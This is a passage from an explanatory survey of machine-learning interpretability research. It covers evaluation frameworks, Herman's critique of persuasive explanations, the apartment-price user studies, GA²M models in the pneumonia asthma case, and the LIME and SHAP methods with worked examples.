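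They described several other ways a problem can be incomplete. Scientists can't specify in advance what would count as new knowledge. Engineers can't list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, and a bank's idea of a fair lending decision may be too abstract to write into a program. Their last case, a conflict between goals such as privacy and accuracy, fits the argument less well, because both goals are well defined and people only need to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

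They argued that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem well and tested the system thoroughly in real use. Their examples were ad servers, machines that sort mail by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance. Mail sorting fits the first reason, since a misrouted letter does little harm. Collision avoidance can only fit the second, because a failure could kill hundreds of people. The ad server is a doubtful example. If it learned to show well-paid jobs mainly to men, it would do harm that counting clicks would not measure, and by their own account that is a case of incompleteness.

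The argument shows why a good score may not satisfy people, but not that an explanation will give them what they lack. Doshi-Velez and Kim claimed only that explanations are one way to make the gaps visible. That works only if the explanation is faithful to the model and the reader notices the gap.

### Three ways to test a tool for doctors

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that raises an alarm when a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within twelve hours. Each alarm comes with a few reasons, such as a fast pulse and low blood pressure, and the company says these make the tool interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim described three kinds of evaluation that the company could use.

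*Application-grounded* evaluation uses real people doing the real task. The hospital could randomly assign doctors to see the alarms with or without reasons, then compare how many patients with sepsis got antibiotics in time and how many false alarms the doctors dismissed. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted a comparison with explanations written by people, which here could be notes from an experienced colleague. If a trial on the wards is impractical, doctors can work through the records of past patients instead. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence that the reasons help, but it takes a lot of experts' time.

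*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people, but on a simpler task. The company could recruit several hundred people online, teach them about an imaginary illness with four symptoms, and give them explanations in the same format as the tool's. It could allow some only ten seconds per case, to learn which formats work under time pressure. Such an experiment is cheaper and easier to control. It can show that people follow short lists of reasons more easily than long ones, but it can't show that doctors will treat patients better.

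Participants in such an experiment can choose the better of two explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggested two more demanding tasks. In *forward simulation*, people get an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output. Suppose the explanation is that the tool raises an alarm when a patient's temperature is above 38.5 °C and their pulse is above 110. For a patient with a temperature of 39 °C and a pulse of 105, the correct answer is "no alarm", even if the patient has sepsis, because the task is to predict the tool's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, people also see the output and have to say what change to the input would give a different output. Here, a pulse of 111 would be enough. Forward simulation turns Lipton's simulatability into a score, although people may use an explanation added after training and don't have to reproduce every calculation.

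*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. The company measures a proxy, or stand-in, for a good explanation, such as the number of reasons per alarm. It might report that it cut the average from nine to three without losing accuracy. This is quick and cheap, but the result matters to doctors only if somebody has already shown that shorter lists help people. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended it mainly where such evidence exists, but also allowed it for early-stage methods or where an experiment on people would be unethical.

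They mainly advised researchers to match the evaluation to the claim. A company that says its tool helps doctors has to test it with doctors, or at least on a closely related task, but a mathematician who has found a faster way to fit short rule lists doesn't need human participants.

The harder problem was to connect the three kinds of evaluation, so that simple tests could predict the results of more demanding ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method. One cell might show how well a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under thirty. An algorithm could then search the table for hidden factors that make a method suit a task, much as a film website predicts what a viewer will like from other people's ratings. They guessed that preventing errors at a patient's bedside and removing abusive posts from social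 media might need similar explanations, because both require a quick decision about a single case, while a scientist exploring a large biological dataset may have days. Other likely factors were the user's expertise and the number and type of units in an explanation, such as single measurements or typical patients.

They acknowledged that the table would be expensive. Even ten tasks and ten methods would require a hundred experiments in real applications.

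### A definition that does not require a person

*A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017), the first paper in the WHI 2017 proceedings, offered a definition of interpretability that needs no experiments on people. It defined interpretability relative to a *target model*, which can be a person, a simple algorithm or something more capable than any human. A procedure is interpretable to the target model if it provides information that makes the target model better at its task.

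Let M be the target, M(I) the target after it has received information I, and e the expected error on the cases of interest. The procedure that provided the information is δ-interpretable if

e(M(I)) ≤ δ · e(M),

where M(I) must belong to the same class of models as M. A δ of 0.5 means that the error has at least halved, and lower values are better. The condition about the class stops the procedure from simply replacing the target with a more powerful model. If the target is linear, for instance, the procedure can tell it which inputs to use or how to weight them. It can't tell it how two inputs interact, because a linear model has no way to use that information.

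Their main example was a linear model that predicted people's medical costs from 32 broad groups of diagnoses. Its average error was 103.64% of the mean cost. A more complex model with 264 narrower groups had an error of 96.52%. Researchers used a selection procedure to pick 19 of the narrower groups, and adding these to the linear model reduced its error to 95.83%. The ratio of the new error to the original is about 0.925, so the procedure is 0.925-interpretable for this target.

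In another example, the target was an engineer at a semiconductor plant. Dhurandhar and colleagues showed him a list of at most four rules learned from production data. He identified a problem with certain gas flows and fixed it, and the share of silicon wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%. The failure rate therefore fell from 20% to 19%, which gives δ = 19/20 = 0.95.

They added a second condition for robustness. A target's error usually rises on deliberately altered cases, and γ caps the rise with the procedure's help at a fraction of the rise without it. Suppose a target's error is 20% on ordinary cases and 30% on altered ones without help, and 18% and 23% with help. Then δ is 18/20 = 0.9 and γ is 5/10 = 0.5. They entered γ as 0 in several examples where nobody had tested robustness, and a reader could easily mistake that 0 for perfect robustness.

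Doshi-Velez and Kim's proxies always stand in for a person, so someone has to know what people find easy. Dhurandhar and colleagues avoid that problem by using a number that anyone can calculate, but it only allows comparisons between procedures that help the same target with the same task. The condition about the class is also less strict than it appears. The improved cost model has 19 more diagnosis variables than the original, so it belongs to the same class only if that class includes linear models with any number of inputs. Lipton's linear model with 5,000 features, which nobody can follow, would then also qualify.

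A more basic problem is that δ measures benefit, and people can benefit without understanding anything. If someone had told the engineer to turn down a particular gas flow, the yield might have risen by the same amount. *TIP*, a longer version of the paper, compares the procedure to a teacher and the target to a pupil whose parent can only judge the lessons by whether the pupil's results change. If the results get worse, δ is above 1 and the teacher is "interpretable but bad". *TIP* argues that even people who want to know whether they have understood something have to test themselves on a relevant task. This is right, but the choice of task matters a great deal, because forward simulation tests whether the engineer understands the model, while the yield tests whether his factory works.

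Sometimes people want an explanation of a single prediction but don't intend to act on it. For these cases, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested measuring the person's satisfaction or their confidence in the complex model, although a misleading explanation could score very well on both.

### Herman's objection: explanations that persuade

Herman (2017) raised this danger at the Long Beach symposium in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. She called an explanation *descriptive* if it matches the model as closely as its format allows, for example as closely as a decision tree of a given size can. A *persuasive* explanation gives up some of that faithfulness to suit the user's abilities, knowledge or preferences. Shortening an explanation so that people can understand it also makes it persuasive in her sense, even if no deceit is involved.

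Herman argued that testing explanations on people pushes the field towards persuasion. People find it easier to understand and trust a model that fits their expectations. Suppose the sepsis tool relies mostly on how often nurses have measured a patient's blood pressure, because nurses check more often when they are worried. Doctors expect to see pulse and temperature, so they would probably rate a false explanation that mentioned those above an accurate one. Journals and conferences tend to publish the methods that score best, and other researchers copy them, so explanations could become more agreeable and less accurate without anyone intending it.

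She applied this to Doshi-Velez and Kim's table of tasks and methods. She thought their search for hidden factors was worth pursuing, but the results would be biased unless the table had a balanced selection of tasks, methods and measures. Even if researchers discovered which human traits made an explanation successful, they couldn't control how much accuracy they gave up to make it easier to understand.

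The simpler of Herman's two suggested remedies is to make the explanation in two steps. Researchers first fit the most faithful explanation they can, such as a decision tree forty levels deep, and check it against the model without involving people. They then simplify it for human readers, for example by cutting the tree to ten levels, and compare the two versions to measure how much faithfulness was lost.

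Her other remedy is to put the user's beliefs into the formula that the explanation minimises, by adding the term

C · Σ (y_user − y_expl)².

Here y_user is what the user expects for each case, y_expl is what the explanation predicts, and C, from 0 to 1, is how strongly the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose the tool puts a patient's risk at 0.8 and the doctor expects 0.4. Suppose also that the rest of the formula is the squared difference between the explanation's prediction and the tool's output. The explanation that minimises the total then gives a risk of (0.8 + 0.4C)/(1 + C). This is 0.8 if C is 0, about 0.67 if C is 0.5, and 0.6 if C is 1, so anyone can see how far the explanation has moved towards the doctor's opinion. Herman recognised that finding out what users believe takes a lot of resources, and that any human trait left out of the formula would still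 cause bias.

Herman's position paper has no experiment, and in a note on its entry in the symposium's proceedings she wrote that she was unhappy with its writing and presentation. Later evidence supports part of her worry. In experiments for *HIVE* (2021), a method for testing visual explanations on people, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. This shows that finding an explanation convincing is a poor guide to whether the prediction is right. It doesn't show that people prefer false explanations, because an explanation of a wrong prediction can still be faithful. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) applies Herman's distinction to the reasons language models write for their own answers, which many researchers treat as persuasive rather than descriptive.

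Her objection is strongest against tests in which people rate explanations or choose the one they like best, and much weaker against forward simulation. Doctors who believed that the sepsis tool relied on pulse and temperature would often predict its alarms wrongly and so score poorly.

The application-grounded test gives less protection against false explanations that people find convincing. Suppose doctors alone judge 80% of cases correctly and the tool judges 90% correctly. If an invented explanation persuades the doctors to follow the tool every time, they will also reach 90%. Their error has halved, so δ is 0.5, yet they have learned nothing true about how the tool works and will repeat all its mistakes. That may be acceptable for a hospital that only wants better decisions on similar patients, but one that wants its doctors to catch the tool's mistakes needs to test that separately.

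### Experiments with apartment prices

Hanna Wallach, who spoke at the first WHI and sat on the Long Beach panel, worked on experiments that did test it. The list of *Poster spotlights* (2017) from the NIPS workshop on safety-critical environments includes an early version, and the full results followed in February 2018. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total and hypotheses registered in advance. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, these experiments were human-grounded, because the participants were members of the public recruited online.

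Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. The researchers varied two things often assumed to make a model interpretable. The model used either two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. This made four groups, and the first two experiments added a fifth group with no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the researchers chose and rounded the numbers so that all four versions of the model gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

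In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. As the researchers had expected, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, a task called forward simulation.

The researchers had also expected these participants to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it was a good idea, but they found no significant difference from participants who used the eight-input black box. Participants with any version of the model did better than those without one, but they would have done better still by simply accepting its predictions.

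The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented one apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to its predicted price. People who saw the weights corrected this less than people who saw a black box. The later experiments tested whether this result would hold up and examined why it occurred.

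| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Did seeing the weights make people worse at correcting the model on the three-bathroom apartment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before they saw the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about odd apartments, and nobody had to guess the model's prediction | Yes without the warning, no with it |

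The third experiment also used a more refined measure of how far people followed the model, the *weight of advice*. This is |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ is a person's first estimate, u₂ is the final one and m is the model's prediction. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The researchers again found no significant difference between the readable two-input model and the eight-input black box. Telling people that the black box's predictions came from a human expert made no difference either.

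Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought information overload was the most likely reason people missed the mistakes, because people busy with a display full of numbers may not notice that an apartment is unusual. In the first two experiments, people who could simulate the model well had also just written down a price that was too high, which may have influenced their final estimate. The fourth experiment removed that step and the effect remained, which favours overload. The warning is weaker evidence than it seems, because it told people to take the unusual combination into account, which could have closed the gap whatever its cause. The eight-input model with visible weights, which showed people the most information, produced the worst results for simulation, following and accuracy in the first two experiments, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

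These results bear on Doshi-Velez and Kim's hope that simple tests can predict the results of more demanding ones. Fewer inputs and visible weights are both common proxies for interpretability. Together they improved forward simulation, but they did not help people decide when to rely on the model, and showing the weights sometimes made that harder. A good score on forward simulation therefore does not show that people will catch the model's mistakes.

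It is less clear how far the findings apply to the sepsis tool. The participants were not experts, the task carried no real risk, and the researchers used only one model. Participants given the two-input model could see six facts about each apartment that it ignored, which may have made it seem crude. A doctor who used the tool every day would have time to get used to its display. The researchers themselves benefited from a readable model, since they designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing the large weight on bathrooms. Someone who studies a model at leisure may therefore find its faults more easily than someone who has to use it to make a decision.

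Explanations added to black boxes have also given people little help. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes two experiments on whether saliency maps helped people predict a network's output. The maps did not help in the experiment that used questions about pictures, and they helped only slightly in the other.

### How often researchers test with people

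Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms have become standard. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists their classification of evaluations among the most common and still calls testing with people the gold standard. Most researchers choose functionally-grounded evaluation, which takes the least effort because it uses proxies instead of human subjects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which covers methods that score each input's contribution to a prediction, reports that most evaluations of such methods are of this kind. Application-grounded evaluations are rare, though they are often the most useful for decisions. The number of proxies has also grown. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) cites a review that found more than 400 evaluation metrics in 41 families.

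Estimates of how many papers include tests with people vary widely. The lowest comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested a method on people. But they counted a paper as having no such test if it reported its experiment only in the main text or used a different phrase in the abstract. The true share is therefore almost certainly higher, and the paper's title is too strong. Suh and colleagues pointed out that even if their count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%.

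Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Wortman Vaughan from the apartment experiments, give a more believable figure in *Position* (2026). They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. By this count, 11% of the papers included user studies, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the 11% is approximate. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where they noted that user studies are more common. An earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five tested with users. The two reviews selected papers differently, so they don't prove a decline, but there is no sign of the growth that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted.

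The quality of the tests is also a problem. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report the number of participants. Many relied on students, even where the intended users were doctors or pilots, and some had only two or three experts. In many, the researchers only asked participants whether they found a method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously bad alternative. Herman's objection applies most strongly to these tests.

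Medicine has more user studies than most fields, but many don't hold up on closer reading. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues kept only 82 of the 274 healthcare papers that had passed their earlier screening for user studies. Among the rejected papers, 84 contained no evaluation with users, 39 did not evaluate the explanation itself, and 19 used a simulated AI instead of a trained model. In another 18, the participants lacked the relevant knowledge, as when people without medical training judged a tool for predicting breast cancer. Doshi-Velez and Kim might still have accepted these 18 as human-grounded studies if the papers had made no claims about doctors.

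The shortage is probably due mainly to the expense and effort of human experiments, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had expected. A researcher can compute a proxy in an afternoon, whereas an experiment with doctors needs ethical approval, money and months of work. But Doshi-Velez and Kim had recommended proxies mainly where somebody had already done the human experiments, and few researchers have.

Practitioners don't seem to evaluate explanations much better. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and only four of them had run a user study. About three-quarters said the explanations had helped at least moderately, though people who liked them may have been more willing to answer. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was good.

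## Readable models or explanations of opaque ones

The model in the apartment-price experiments had at most eight inputs, so the researchers could print its weights. Few models behind important decisions are that simple. Some people at the four meetings therefore wanted to build *intelligible models*, which predict well but remain readable, while others preferred to explain black boxes after training. Both groups had papers at the first WHI. The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* list one on learning logical rules and another on making ensembles of trees interpretable. Which group was right depends largely on how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, and on whether a later explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes.

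### Additive models

Statisticians invented a promising kind of readable model in the 1980s. A *generalised additive model* (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ).

Here xⱼ is one input, such as a patient's age, fⱼ is the curve for that input, and the constant β₀ sets the average level. E[y] is the predicted average outcome, which is a probability p for a yes-or-no outcome such as death. The function g converts this probability to a scale suited to adding the inputs' effects, usually the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

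With curves, the predicted risk can stay flat until the age of fifty and then climb. A doctor can read the contribution of a patient's age straight off the graph, because it is the same whatever the patient's other measurements. For the same reason, the model can't learn that cancer matters more at some ages than at others. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used an extended version called GA²M, which adds terms for selected pairs of inputs:

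g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

People can view each pair term as a grid coloured by risk. The training procedure first fits the curves for single inputs, then ranks all possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors and keeps the best few. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model has 46 inputs and includes ten of the 1,035 possible pairs (46 × 45/2).

The contributions are easy to convert into risks. In a group of patients where about 10% die, the average log odds are about −2.2. A term that contributes +1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, which raises an average patient's risk from 10% to 23%.

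### The pneumonia study

Caruana often used this study to argue for intelligible models, including in his Barcelona talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* (2016). The study goes back to a large mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer.

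Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk of death to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Another method in the project learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the network, but people could read its rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger for these patients, but they thought the pattern in the records was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical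 Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana added that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get to a hospital faster.

The pattern was dangerous because the project's aim was to use its predictions to decide who needed hospital care. If doctors had sent asthma patients home because of their low predicted risk, those patients would have lost the treatment that made their risk low.

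The team was sure that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix this, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they rejected the network because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have rated them as safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

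Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on one of the project's datasets. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and had 46 inputs from medical histories, physical examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also trained models on nearly 200,000 patients, with 3,956 inputs, to predict which patients would return to hospital within thirty days.

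| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (ensemble of trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (ensemble of trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA²M did best on pneumonia and practically tied with the best ensemble on hospital readmission. The comparison did not include a neural network, the kind of model the 1990s team had been afraid to use. Caruana and colleagues say that the old network's AUC on the pneumonia data was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's, which would put it at about 0.86, level with the GA²M. They did not test a modern deep network. Logistic regression was also at a disadvantage because it used age and other measurements grouped into ranges chosen by doctors. When the GA²M used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about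 0.01, so most of its lead over logistic regression probably came from fitting its own curves to the measurements.

The new model also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Its other graphs contained patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower risk, probably because these patients too got earlier and more aggressive care. The odd shape of the heart rate graph led the researchers to discover that the dataset had no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered both normal and unmeasured rates as 0, and 91% of patients had that value.

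A GA²M is easy to edit because the asthma term is a separate part of the sum. Suppose a patient would have an average risk of 10% without the term, and the term contributes −0.3. This lowers the log odds to −2.5 and the predicted risk to 7.6%. An expert can delete the term, which brings the risk back to 10%, or redraw it so that it contributes +0.5, which raises the risk to about 15%. Deleting a term does not push the predictions up or down overall, because the researchers shift every term so that it averages zero over the training patients.

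The right value for the redrawn asthma term has to come from medical knowledge. Hospitals treated nearly all the asthma patients aggressively, so the data can't show how risky asthma is without that treatment. The edited model would probably score slightly worse on the held-out patients, among whom asthma was associated with survival, so someone who chose between the two versions by AUC would choose the unedited one, which is more dangerous.

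Caruana advised against the alternative of removing asthma from the data before training. A model trained without it could learn part of the same pattern from related inputs such as wheezing, where people would be less likely to find it. He also pointed out that the unedited model is suitable for some purposes. For example, an insurer predicting how many patients will die under existing care needs a model in which asthma lowers the predicted risk.

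Readable graphs can still mislead people. The pneumonia model's predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but overfitting or an unmeasured variable could also be responsible. They warned that the graphs show correlations and that adding or removing other inputs would change them. *FlagGAM* (2026), which proposes an additive model built from rules, also warns that its rules may reflect bias or measurement errors, and that people shouldn't use them as diagnostic thresholds until experts have checked them.

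A readable model can also be too large to read in full. The hospital readmission model had 4,456 terms, and nobody can study that many graphs. Caruana and colleagues instead showed the six largest contributions to the prediction for each of three patients. One had a predicted risk of 93%, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. A doctor reading such a list sees an explanation of a single prediction, much as with a black box, but these six numbers are exact parts of the model's calculation.

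### The case for explaining any model

At the first WHI, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that researchers should separate the explanation from the model. A model-agnostic method treats the model as a black box, supplying inputs and observing outputs, so it works on anything from a neural network to a forest of a thousand decision trees.

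Ribeiro and colleagues' main reason for explaining opaque models was accuracy. To judge whether a sentence is favourable, a model has to handle a vocabulary of many thousands of words and combinations such as "not bad". They thought no short list of rules or additive model could do this well, and they expected the same difficulty with images and sound. The parts of a readable model may also be meaningless in these fields. Many language systems turn each word into a long list of numbers, and nobody could interpret a curve for the 57th number, whereas a separate explanation can use the words themselves.

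They also argued that different people need different explanations. They cited one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. A readable model limits everyone to one format, while a model-agnostic method can explain the same prediction differently to a statistician and a patient. It also lets hospital staff keep the kind of explanation they know when the hospital replaces its model, and lets engineers compare two very different models in the same terms.

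Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that explaining an opaque model is not always the better choice. People may prefer a readable model when it is as accurate as a black box, and the law or ethics may require an exact explanation. A complex model may also use an input in one way for one patient and in the opposite way for another, so explanations of single predictions can appear to contradict each other. Users also have more difficulty correcting a model they know only through its explanations.

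### How LIME works

The same three researchers had published their own method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a few months earlier in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It relies on the fact that a complicated curve often looks nearly straight if one examines a short enough piece of it. LIME makes no attempt to describe the whole model, but fits a simple one to its behaviour near a single case:

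1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make several thousand altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed. For a photograph, this means greying out patches.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls as it becomes less like the original. The usual formula is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
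5. Select a small number of parts, for example six, that best account for the outputs.
6. Fit a linear model to those parts, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count for more, and show its weights to the user.

Explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took less than three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

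In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" came from the message headers and appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages were about atheism.

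The researchers also trained a version without many of these accidental clues and tested both on web pages about the two subjects. The original had been more accurate on held-out messages, at 94.0% to 88.6%, but it was right on only 57.3% of the web pages, compared with 69.0% for the cleaned version. Most of the people recruited online, who had no training in machine learning, could tell from the explanations which classifier would do better on new material. Other participants improved the original by marking words for removal, each spending under four minutes a round. Explanations after training can therefore also help people repair a model, though here the engineers had to retrain it after each round.

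In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier badly. All its training photographs of wolves had snow in them and none of its photographs of huskies did, so it learned to detect snow. Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations clearly helped, although the experiment had no comparison group that took a second look without them, and a single planted fault is easier to find than the unknown faults of a real system.

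Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on classifiers simple enough that they knew which inputs mattered, at most ten for any one case. LIME found over 90% of these inputs. This is good evidence for simple models but weaker evidence for deep networks, where nobody has a correct answer to check LIME against. They also described cases in which LIME must fail, such as a classifier that labels brownish photographs as "retro". No single patch is responsible for that label, so a list of patches can't explain it.

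Their own example, the sentence "This is not bad", shows a more common difficulty. When LIME explained why a neural network had classified the sentence as positive, it gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", because the two words together led to that prediction. A reader could easily conclude that the network takes "bad" as praise. In November 2016, *Nothing Else Matters*, by the same researchers, proposed a version that explains a prediction with an if-then rule. They wanted to measure how often people believe they can predict the model's output and how often those people are right. A list of weights doesn't help people judge when their predictions will be right.

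### One form behind several methods

By late 2016 there were several methods for scoring how much each input contributed to a prediction, with little guidance on how to choose between them. Lundberg and Lee (2016) addressed this in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, their prize-winning Barcelona paper. The scheme they found behind LIME and several other methods is a sum:

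g(x′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢxᵢ′.

Each xᵢ′ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is missing. The constant φ₀ is the output when every input is missing, and φᵢ is the credit that input i receives. Two of the other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, were made for neural networks and pass credit backwards through the layers. The methods differ only in how they calculate the credits.

Lundberg and Lee then asked which credits satisfy three reasonable conditions. The credits must add up to the model's actual output. Two inputs that always have the same effect must get equal credit. And if someone changes the model so that an input raises the output more in every situation, its credit must not fall. The economist Peyton Young had proved in 1985 that only one set of values meets these conditions. They are the *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley had devised to divide the winnings of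 a team among its players:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't contain i. Here n is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and f(S) is the model's output given only the inputs in S. The formula gives the average change in the output when i is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the inputs one at a time.

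Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B. Its output is 0.1 when it knows neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.9 with both. There are only two orders:

| Order | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.25. Together with the starting value of 0.1, they add up to the output of 0.9.

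LIME gives a different answer for the same model. Suppose it gives the original case a weight of 1, a copy with one input removed a weight of ½, and a copy with both removed a weight of ¼. The best-fitting linear model then has a constant of about −0.03 and coefficients of about 0.60 for A and 0.30 for B. These add up to about 0.87, so LIME's explanation doesn't quite match the prediction it is meant to explain. The difference comes entirely from the weights. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make LIME's procedure produce Shapley values. In their test on a complicated decision tree, LIME's usual weights sometimes even reversed the direction of an input's effect.

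*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) extended the result to six methods and named the scores SHAP. The result gave researchers a principled reason to prefer one set of scores over the others. But Young's proof shows only that Shapley values are the fair way to divide credit, given the three conditions, and a fair division can leave out much of what the model does. A second model with outputs of 0.1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.9 for the same four situations would also give A and B scores of 0.55 and 0.25. Yet without A, the first model's output falls to 0.2 and the second's only to 0.35. The scores can't distinguish the two models because they split the joint effect of A and B between A's score and B's. A GA²M would show that joint effect as a separate term.

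Researchers also have to decide what it means for an input to be missing, because most models require a value for every input. Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over the values that the missing input could have. To simplify this, they usually assume that the inputs are independent of one another, which can create impossible cases, such as a newborn with forty earlier hospital stays. The explanation then depends partly on how the model treats patients who could not exist. Exact calculation is also impractical, because the 46 inputs of the pneumonia data have 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in general, so SHAP users mostly work with approximations.

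With these tools, the 1990s team would have had less reason to reject its neural network. A Shapley score would probably have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and combining the scores for thousands of patients might have revealed the same effect for chest pain. Lundberg and Lee found a similar oddity in a model of 2,000 trees that predicted income from census data. Marital status was the strongest predictor, which suggested that many people had reported their household's joint income. But a doctor who found the asthma pattern in a network still couldn't remove it by deleting a term.

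### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Many researchers judged saliency maps by whether they highlighted the object in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, including WHI organiser Been Kim, tested whether the maps depended on the network at all.

In one test, they replaced the trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change a great deal. In the other, they trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. It memorised over 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should look different for this network.

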